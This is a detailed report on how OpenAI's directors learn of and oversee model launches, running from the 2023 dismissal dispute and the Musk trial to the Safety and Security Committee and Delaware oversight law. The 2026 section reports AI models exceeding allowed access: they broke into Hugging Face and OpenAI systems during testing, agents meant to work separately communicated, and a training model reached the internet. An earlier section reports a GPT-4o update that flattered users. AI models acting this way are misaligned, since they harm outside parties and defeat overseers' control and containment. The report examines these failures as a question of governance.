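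Only one section of Sutskever's memo dealt with the DSB. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before he wrote it, so the GPT-4 Turbo episode of 2023 cannot have first turned him against Altman. It is unclear how much the India test influenced any of the directors.

Altman's dismissal lasted four days, according to Gerut (2024) in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. Most of the pressure on the directors came from OpenAI's own staff, who had the option of joining Microsoft. In a message to employees, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for having been "ready to welcome all of us" if he could not return to OpenAI. Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* includes the message and lists the new directors: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board of directors, and Microsoft gained a non-voting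 observer on it.

Altman returned before anyone had investigated the accusations, so his return is not evidence that they were false. It does show that the directors' power to dismiss a chief executive, their strongest remedy for being misinformed, was hard to use when employees wanted him back.

### The WilmerHale review

The new directors had promised an independent review. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale. D'Angelo was not on the committee; he had voted for the dismissal and was therefore an obvious witness.

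The committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024. According to OpenAI, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. The interviewees included former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives.

WilmerHale's review was broad enough to cover the DSB. It examined management and governance problems that people had raised with the former directors, and others that the firm identified itself. The lawyers very probably saw the GPT-4 Turbo screenshots, since the directors had them before they voted. But OpenAI's published summary does not mention the DSB or any particular launch.

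In its published conclusions, WilmerHale found that the former directors' announcement had accurately given their reasons and that they had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later admitted that he had not checked Murati's account with the people it concerned, which fits that criticism.

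WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that the directors could properly have kept him, but not that he had done nothing wrong. The finding about the announcement is also limited, because the directors could have described their reasons accurately and still have been mistaken about Altman.

The conclusion most relevant to the DSB is that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This can be consistent with Toner's complaint of false information about safety processes, because a director who hears that the DSB has approved three features, then finds that it approved only one, may stop trusting the chief executive without believing that the other two are dangerous. Taylor made the same distinction when he told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust", as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board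 of directors* (2024) reports.

WilmerHale was describing the directors' motives, though its wording makes it easy to conclude that safety had nothing to do with the matter. The firm could have found that the directors were not worried about product safety even if every disputed statement about the DSB was false. With access to OpenAI's records, its lawyers should have been able to establish how many of the three features the DSB had approved. If they did, OpenAI has not published the answer.

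### The unpublished findings

OpenAI released a summary of a few paragraphs but no underlying report. It is unclear how much WilmerHale put in writing. OODA Loop writes that the lawyers submitted a report, but in its summary OpenAI mentions only that they briefed the committee several times.

Toner and McCauley objected in their May 2024 article in The Economist that OpenAI had given few specifics to support its conclusion and had withheld the report from employees, the press and the public. Taylor and Summers defended the review in their reply by citing its scale and its finding on product safety. The scale is good reason to think that WilmerHale did serious work, but nobody outside can check the conclusion while the supporting facts are private.

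Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such reports confidential. Employees may speak more freely to investigators if their words stay private, and a company that publishes its lawyers' advice may lose the legal privilege that keeps that advice from opponents in court. But OpenAI could have published the number of approved features without naming any witnesses.

Musk's lawyers later also objected that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely kept the review out of the trial because she did not want a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on its findings. The jury therefore assessed Altman's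 honesty without hearing WilmerHale's conclusions.

### What Musk had to prove

Musk filed the case on 5 August 2024, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. His main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first meant that they had used money given for a charitable purpose for something else, and the second that they had kept gains they should in fairness give up. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach, a claim that could succeed only if OpenAI had committed the breach. He wanted up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

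Skipping a safety review was not in itself a ground for either claim. Evidence about the DSB could help Musk only indirectly, by suggesting that OpenAI had put profit ahead of its mission or that Altman was not reliably truthful. Wang reports that Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

The expert evidence also had little to do with the disputed releases. Musk's safety expert, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave opinions on the dangers of AI and the incentives to build it, but none on OpenAI's specific safety practices. Musk's lawyers also agreed not to ask Schizer, their expert on nonprofits, about Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, which presumably ruled out asking him whether Microsoft should have obtained the DSB's approval in India.

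The launches mattered more to the dispute over credibility. Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Musk's lawyers challenged Altman's credibility with evidence from a series of former colleagues who doubted what he told them.

### The witnesses and OpenAI's challenges to them

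Toner, McCauley and Murati testified in recorded depositions, which the judge told jurors to treat like live testimony. Zilis testified in person about the ChatGPT launch, and Campbell testified about the India test.

Before any of the witnesses appeared, the judge granted a request from OpenAI's lawyers to exclude as hearsay a Wall Street Journal article of 28 March 2025 about Altman's dismissal, evidently Hagey's. She also excluded the parts of the depositions that quoted the article or responded to its text, including a passage in which a lawyer questioned McCauley about it.

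Musk may have lost his best evidence on the three GPT-4 features because of this. McCauley confirmed a list of incidents that a lawyer put to her, and the list closely matches Hagey's account. If the lawyer was reading from the article, the jury probably never heard her confirm them. Her answer would still be sworn evidence, but it would be weaker than testimony in her own words because she would have been agreeing to a journalist's description. Toner, by contrast, could answer questions about the Economist article because she had helped write it.

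Eddy challenged Zilis's memory and brought out that she had voted for the 2023 Microsoft contract that Musk was attacking. The jury also saw a 2018 message in which Zilis asked Musk whether to stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". She had originally been Musk's co-plaintiff but left the case at her own request before the trial.

Zilis criticised Altman's candour, but she had not been candid with the other directors either. She did not tell Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. She said a confidentiality agreement had prevented her from telling anyone. This damages her general credibility but gives little reason to think she secretly knew about ChatGPT in advance, particularly as Toner and McCauley gave compatible accounts.

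Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI director, responded less directly to the accusations. He testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Kolter became a director in August 2024, so he had no first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI handled ChatGPT, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

Altman testified that trust between him and the directors had broken down and that there had been "a big difference of opinion". When Molo, Musk's lawyer, told him that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", he said he was not aware of it "in those words". Gonzalez Rogers reminded jurors that lawyers' questions were not facts. Molo's list of people who distrusted Altman therefore could not replace their testimony.

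In his closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that witnesses had answered "I don't recall" or "I don't remember" between 150 and 200 times, nearly always on Musk's side, according to The Ringer (2026). He was explaining why the law sets deadlines for lawsuits, the argument that proved decisive in the case.

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to FindLaw, the limitation periods were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he realised only in 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion, that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers responded with old emails, tweets and term sheets suggesting he had believed this years earlier.

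The verdict form put the deadline questions first. According to Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits*, the jurors found that both claims were filed too late and, as the form instructed, skipped the remaining questions. They therefore did not decide whether the defendants were liable, whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

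The jury was advisory, so the decision was formally Judge Gonzalez Rogers's. She accepted the verdict the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" about timing.

The verdict depended on what Musk knew about OpenAI's commercial plans and when he knew it. Jurors did not decide any facts about the DSB, including whether the India test lacked approval, whether Altman misstated the number of approved features, or whether he told Murati the truth about GPT-4 Turbo. Evidence about these episodes could not have helped them decide the case. Neither OpenAI nor Altman's critics can fairly cite the verdict as evidence of whether he misled the directors.

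Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only this announcement, and it is unclear whether he has since filed the appeal. The Ringer considers a reversal unlikely because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact and there was no sign that this jury had received improper instructions. A successful appeal would first reopen the question of timing. A second trial might then produce more testimony about the launches, but jurors could decide both of Musk's claims without making a finding about the DSB.

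### Grading the evidence

The trial made more evidence public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required the lawyers to release each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m., so outsiders could read some documents themselves rather than rely on a lawyer's description. No Deployment Safety Board minutes or approval appear to have been released this way.

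The table ranks the available kinds of evidence roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents from the time | Altman's written message about GPT-4 Turbo | What someone wrote, and when | Someone chose which documents to keep or show |
| First-hand testimony under oath | Murati on checking with Kwon; Toner on not being told about ChatGPT | What the witness did, saw or was told | Faulty memory and self-interest |
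| Second-hand testimony under oath | Sutskever on GPT-4 Turbo | What the witness believed when acting | Depends on the original source |
| Interviews and press reports | Kokotajlo on India; Hagey on the three features | Information from people who have not testified | Often unnamed sources, and no cross-examination |
| Company statements | OpenAI's WilmerHale summary; Microsoft's denial about India | The company's official position | The company decides what to include |

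A witness can belong in more than one row. Toner knows first-hand that Altman did not tell her about ChatGPT, but she was not on the DSB, so she could have learned what it had approved only from its records or from somebody who had seen them.

The ranking also has exceptions. Microsoft's confirmation that it used GPT-4 in India is a company statement, but it is among the best evidence in the dispute because Microsoft was contradicting its earlier denial and had nothing obvious to gain. For the same reason, OpenAI's acknowledgement that the former directors had accurately stated their reasons deserves more weight than its praise for Altman.

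Of these four allegations, the complaint about ChatGPT is the best supported. Three former directors gave sworn evidence that Altman had not told them, and OpenAI has not produced a message showing that he did. A document and a first-hand witness support the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, though the complete exchange is not public. The claim about three features relies more on press reporting, supported by McCauley's confirmation. The allegation about the missing approval in India is the weakest, because the people who have described it publicly were mostly repeating what others told them.

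Nearly everyone involved had something at stake. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and the judge ruled that his financial incentives were "directly at issue". His lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour. On the other side, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave its leaders a strong reason to protect Altman's reputation. Taylor and Summers had publicly backed Altman after a review they had overseen.

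Toner and McCauley were defending their decision to dismiss Altman, the most controversial of their time as directors, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Murati was by now a competitor and Zilis was close to Musk, but neither had to justify the dismissal. Murati's and Zilis's complaints about how Altman shared information resembled those of Toner and McCauley, which makes it harder to explain the accusations as the former directors' attempt to excuse a failed dismissal.

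## The directors' safety committee and launches since 2024

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's directors created their own Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC can now delay or stop a release, and in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. But the SSC still gets much of its information from the managers whose decisions it oversees, and little of what they have told it is public.

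### A committee without Altman

OpenAI announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, the day the podcast with Toner's remarks about ChatGPT came out. According to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024), its members were Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and their job was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman also ran the company and made its release decisions, so he was helping to oversee his own work.

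The SSC spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety procedures. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee that did not include Altman or Taylor. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who appears in some trial reports as Jeremy Kolter, became chair. D'Angelo stayed on, as did Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined them. Of the four, only D'Angelo had been a director when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

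OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that the company's leaders would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major model releases. Together with the full board, the SSC could delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". It would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release, and hear from representatives of the safety and security teams.

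In 2022, no published rule gave the directors a right to advance notice of launches. The new rule's obvious weakness is that it covers only "major" releases. A manager would almost certainly have counted GPT-4 as major, but might in good faith have left out ChatGPT. In the dispute over the three GPT-4 features, contact with safety staff would have been more useful than advance notice, because a director who doubted what Altman said could have asked the people who did the reviews.

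The first model the SSC is known to have reviewed was o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. The committee looked at the test results and the criteria OpenAI used to judge the model fit for launch. OpenAI did not say whether the SSC asked for any changes.

### The October 2025 memorandum

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. The Foundation and the company each have a board of directors, and most directors sit on both. The SSC belongs to the Foundation.

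Both attorneys general had a say because OpenAI is a charity incorporated in Delaware that operates in California. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October. The table quotes the terms that matter most for launches. "NFP" in the memorandum means the nonprofit.

| Subject | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | On safety and security, the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" | Only the mission counts, so expected revenue cannot justify a risky launch |
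| Approval | The SSC has "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" | The company needs its agreement for actions "relating to safety and security" |
| Stopping a release | The SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | It can do so even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds |
| Information | The SSC's chair "will receive all information regularly shared with the PBC Board" | The chair also gets any extra safety information that the company's directors get, and can attend their meetings |
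| Separate directors | Within a year, one more director besides the chair "will serve only on the NFP Board" | At least two Foundation directors have no seat on the company's board |

The approval right is the biggest change from 2022, when the directors had no known vote on a product release. The memorandum required the Foundation and the company to establish the right in a contract, which OpenAI had to give to the attorney general but did not have to publish. OpenAI also hasn't published the resolution of 15 September 2024 that gives the SSC its basic powers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "actions relating to safety and security" includes a small update to an existing model, or a decision to resume a test after something has gone wrong.

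The clause on information gives Kolter only what the company's directors receive. If managers tell those directors nothing about a launch, they can also tell Kolter nothing without breaching the clause. Something similar happened with ChatGPT, when Altman told none of the outside directors about the launch.

Under the memorandum, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. The memorandum sets no similar schedule for members of the SSC, although they would be the obvious people to ask about a disputed launch. OpenAI must also give notice before making material changes to the SSC's authority.

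Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the SSC as "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues".

According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled the whole business before October 2025. Afterwards, by the coalition's reading, it controlled only safety and security decisions and the appointment of the company's directors, with a shared power to remove them. If that is right, the SSC now carries out most of the duties that the original structure gave to the directors as a whole.

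### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the second separate seat. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. As an observer, he can hear what the company's directors hear without owing the company a director's duties.

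The appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's condition refers to "at least one current NFP director", which could mean that someone who was already a director in October 2025 had to give up the company seat. Even OpenAI's critics do not seem to read it that way. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page from October 2026, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but calls this the bare minimum and notes that OpenAI acted about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over its safety record.

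In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far the SSC has produced very little that outsiders could verify.

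### From a test result to the committee

OpenAI's main rulebook for dangerous capabilities is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version was still in force in September 2026, though OpenAI had promised to update it. In November 2026 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it manages risk from training to release. Together with the SSC's published powers, these documents describe roughly the following route.

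1. Staff test the model, sometimes with outside help. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is looking for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development.

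2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, examines the evidence. It judges whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI, it can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or protecting it better.

3. Management decides. It can accept or reject what the SAG recommends.

4. The SSC oversees the decision. Company leaders brief it, and it can ask for more information, demand further safeguards or hold up the release.

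The November account describes three stages for a model, which are research, internal use by employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞 that summarizes the account, says that the SAG "may" examine decisions at each stage and that the SSC oversees them. Reviewing a model before each move is better than starting a review only when a launch is near, because a new model used by employees can have access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, and could do serious damage before any customer sees it.

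The SAG is one part of management checking another. Its members depend on the company for their jobs, and they advise the people who run it. If the SAG objects and management overrules it, the SSC needs to learn about both the objection and the decision, because a briefing that gave only management's conclusion could make a disputed launch look uncontroversial.

OpenAI handles incidents under a separate internal response plan. It describes the plan in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Staff assess how serious an incident is, notify "appropriate internal teams", investigate it and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. OpenAI says it will present material changes in the framework to the SSC, but the framework includes no promise to tell the SSC about incidents, such as a failure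 to contain a model. The response plan is unpublished and may include such a promise.

### GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o was the first big test of the original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

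"We basically failed at the process," one of them said. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

The staff knew about the tight schedule well in advance. In April the preparedness representative discussed it with company leaders, including Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed, and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready.

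The fallback was a sensible precaution because it meant that a bad result would not force managers to either cancel a public launch or ignore the result. But somebody still had to recognise a bad result in time, and the team had warned the SAG that it would have little time to analyse the findings. A review body that gets results just before a launch can catch an obvious danger more easily than a subtle one.

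Company leaders set the date and agreed to the fallback. The Post's report does not mention any role for the outside directors. OpenAI did not create the SSC until about two weeks after the launch. Under the 2023 framework, safety reports were supposed to go to the directors as well as to executives, but there is no public evidence that anyone told the outside directors the tests had been rushed. Altman, who had rejoined the board of directors in March, must at least have known the launch date.

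OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that staff had found the launch stressful but denied that the company had skimped on safety. She said it had held back some features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. No serious harm from the hurried tests has come to light. The complaint about them is similar to Rosie Campbell's about the India test, that employees learned the launch date came first, even though the outcome was tolerable. Jan Leike, the alignment lead, resigned within days of the launch, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

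### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In an account published that May, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It decided to go ahead with the release, and later called this the wrong decision.

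OpenAI did not name the person who decided. There is no public evidence that anyone told the SSC about the testers' doubts before the launch, or about the withdrawal at the time.

The formal route might not have taken the testers' doubts to the directors' safety committee. OpenAI had published the current Preparedness Framework only ten days earlier, and flattery falls into none of its three categories. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan or agrees with a delusion may harm somebody, but not on the scale that the framework covers. The testers therefore had no threshold to cite, and only an impression to set against the numbers that supporters of the launch had.

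Much the same gap existed when ChatGPT was released in 2022. According to the memorandum, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to stop a release even if the risk thresholds would permit it, which is what this case called for. But the committee could have used that power only if somebody had told it that experienced testers were uneasy.

OpenAI later said it would be willing to block a launch over problems of this kind, even when relying on testers' judgement. That gives testers more influence over managers. It would also help the directors if OpenAI sent the SSC a note whenever it released a model despite such an objection from testers.

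### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to allow full testing, and that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot".

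Several groups of employees had seen signs of trouble. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's reports, a conference presentation and news coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened inside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that AI agents meant to work separately were communicating, but did not grasp what this meant |
| 27 June | Responders connected suspicious activity with the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
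| 4 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity evaluations after a partial fix |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly, after which OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its models' involvement and said the SSC would oversee the investigation |

The responders advised against stopping the evaluation in June, and the company restarted it in July. It is not public which manager, if any, approved either decision. The announcement of 21 July is the earliest public sign that the directors knew anything. They may have heard sooner, perhaps on 5 July, when 日本時事新聞 says OpenAI began treating the crash as a security incident. But Not For Private Gain looked for evidence of this and could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier containment failures.

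Staff might not have told the committee because a large AI company has many faulty tests and strange results, and part-time directors cannot examine them all. One OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that people had come to regard them as normal. That is also the best argument for telling the directors, because the people closest to a recurring problem may stop noticing it. An outsider who saw three such reports in two months might have asked why the tests were still running.

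The SSC's power to delay releases was of little use here because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. But the committee's authority covers "model development and deployment", and resuming a risky evaluation looks like an action "relating to safety and security" that would need its approval. If the contract with the company requires that approval, someone should have asked the SSC before 7 July. Otherwise, the approval right leaves out some of the most dangerous things OpenAI does.

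Afterwards, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its next model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI disclosed further cases on 16 September and introduced a new process for reporting problems internally. Any employee can now propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the SAG settles any disagreement.

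In a smaller incident on 20 September, a model in training got limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's security staff now clearly learn of failures much faster than they did in the early summer. It is unknown whether the SSC also learns of them faster, or what part, if any, it played in ordering these pauses.

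According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the intrusion, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents. Either could obtain the SSC's minutes and the briefings it received, which may then become public.

### Two formal delays

The best public evidence that the SSC has affected launches comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many others, he said, the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that he reported no resistance from the company.

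Kolter testified under oath about his own actions, which is strong evidence that the delays happened. The delays also suggest that management normally waits for the SSC before releasing a major model, because a request for more data can only delay a launch that hasn't happened yet. Nothing comparable is known about the Deployment Safety Board, whose work the two companies appear to have stopped mentioning by 2024.

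But in the passages the coalition quotes, he did not name the models or explain what had worried the committee. His description could fit a two-day delay to finish paperwork or a two-month delay because of a dangerous result. He also spoke of requesting a delay, although the SSC has the power to require one. He may have worded it that way only out of courtesy, but as long as the company always agrees, nobody outside can tell what would happen if it refused.

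There appears to be no public case of the SSC permanently blocking a release, or of OpenAI naming a model that it changed because the committee insisted. OpenAI could disclose the number and length of the delays, and the general reason for each, without helping attackers.

### Overlapping boards and borrowed information

The critics' main structural objection is that the same people are supposed to both supervise the company and run it. Of the Foundation's 11 directors in October 2026, all but Kolter and Christiano also sat on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors serving before Christiano joined had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

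The SSC looks rather better than the two boards as a whole. If its membership has otherwise stayed the same since 2024, two of its five members sit only on the Foundation's board, and only one of the six directors with business ties is on the committee: D'Angelo, whose company Quora is an OpenAI customer. Overlap also has an advantage, because a director who attends both boards' meetings is more likely to hear about a launch than one who attends only the Foundation's. However, that director will often have heard management's case for the launch first.

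The committee's dependence on management is the more serious problem. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. So the SSC could probably get its own analysts if the directors wanted them.

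Critics can cite the trial testimony of Taylor, who chairs both boards. He said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he was not denying that the SSC had a role, but this is still a strange description of a body whose approval the company needs on safety.

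The SSC may also have lost some of the people it could have asked, as staff left OpenAI. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, days before the intrusion became public. Not For Private Gain cites his departure as a warning sign but does not give his reasons, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's culture than the resignation of Leike, who made an explicit complaint when he left.

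The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for each type of risk reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate risks. By the Financial Times's dates, the team was disbanded after the intrusion, so its disbanding could not have contributed to the intrusion, although the *OpenAI Report Card* places the disbanding right before it.

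In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC and the SAG. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the company's handling of their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied that their dealings with outside organisations had gone beyond what their jobs allowed, and asked for clear rules on such contact. They were defending their own conduct, and much of the dispute is still private.

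Their letter says that Balesni was in discussion with board members and senior executives while he worked with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. It is encouraging that at least one researcher could reach directors without waiting for a formal briefing. But such contact depends on employees believing they won't lose their jobs for it, so the effect of the dismissals on the researchers' former colleagues matters to the SSC.

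OpenAI has answered some of the criticism with new procedures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. The SSC could use these documents to check what managers told it about a model that was still far from release.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They do not work for Altman and could give the directors the kind of second opinion that was so hard to get in 2022. That would help with the next disputed launch only if they could take a finding straight to the SSC.

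## What the law and other developers' policies require directors to be told

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's courts have spent thirty years working out how much directors must do to stay informed. Directors must try to set up a way to learn of serious problems, and must respond when they learn of one. The courts have not required managers to tell directors about every launch. Recent AI laws are more specific about safety testing, but most of the reports they require go to regulators or the public.

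### Caremark and the duty to stay informed

The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health care company whose employees' crimes had cost it more than $250 million. Shareholders argued that the directors should have had better controls. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) summarises the decision as requiring directors to judge in good faith that the company's reporting system will bring them "appropriate information" in time, as part of ordinary operations.

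Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in Stone v. Ritter. Directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or have one and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Either way, the plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a company's charter can protect directors from personal liability for carelessness, but not for a sustained failure of oversight.

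### Blue Bell's listeria tests

Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015 its products spread listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. The company recalled everything it sold and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder then sued the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) sets out the facts as the shareholder alleged them, because the court had to accept them as true at that stage.

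Blue Bell's managers had years of warnings. Inspectors found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons in 2009 and again in 2010. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. In January 2014 an outside laboratory reported two positive results within five days, but the results don't appear in the minutes of the directors' meeting on 29 January. In September a manager told the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. According to the complaint, this was the only time they discussed food safety before the recall.

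Blue Bell learned on 13 February 2015 that the Texas health department had also found listeria. The directors met six days later and did not discuss it. Managers first raised listeria with them on 25 February, two days after the company began a limited recall.

A lower court dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside audits and regular reports to the directors on operations, so the judge thought the shareholder was complaining that a reporting system had worked badly, not that there wasn't one.

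The Supreme Court disagreed, because the manual and the audits were part of how managers ran the plants. The directors had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule that managers had to send them safety reports. For a company with one product, food safety was "essential and mission critical". Strine pointed out that managers discuss operations at nearly every directors' meeting, so the duty would mean nothing if that counted as a reporting system.

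The ruling only allowed the shareholder's case to continue. In February 2026 it became the first oversight claim of this kind to go to trial. Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). Two days later, another executive testified that Kruse had stopped further testing after a possible contamination in 2011 and sold the ice cream, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). The trial ended in March. The directors were highly likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026).

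### Boeing's Safety Review Board

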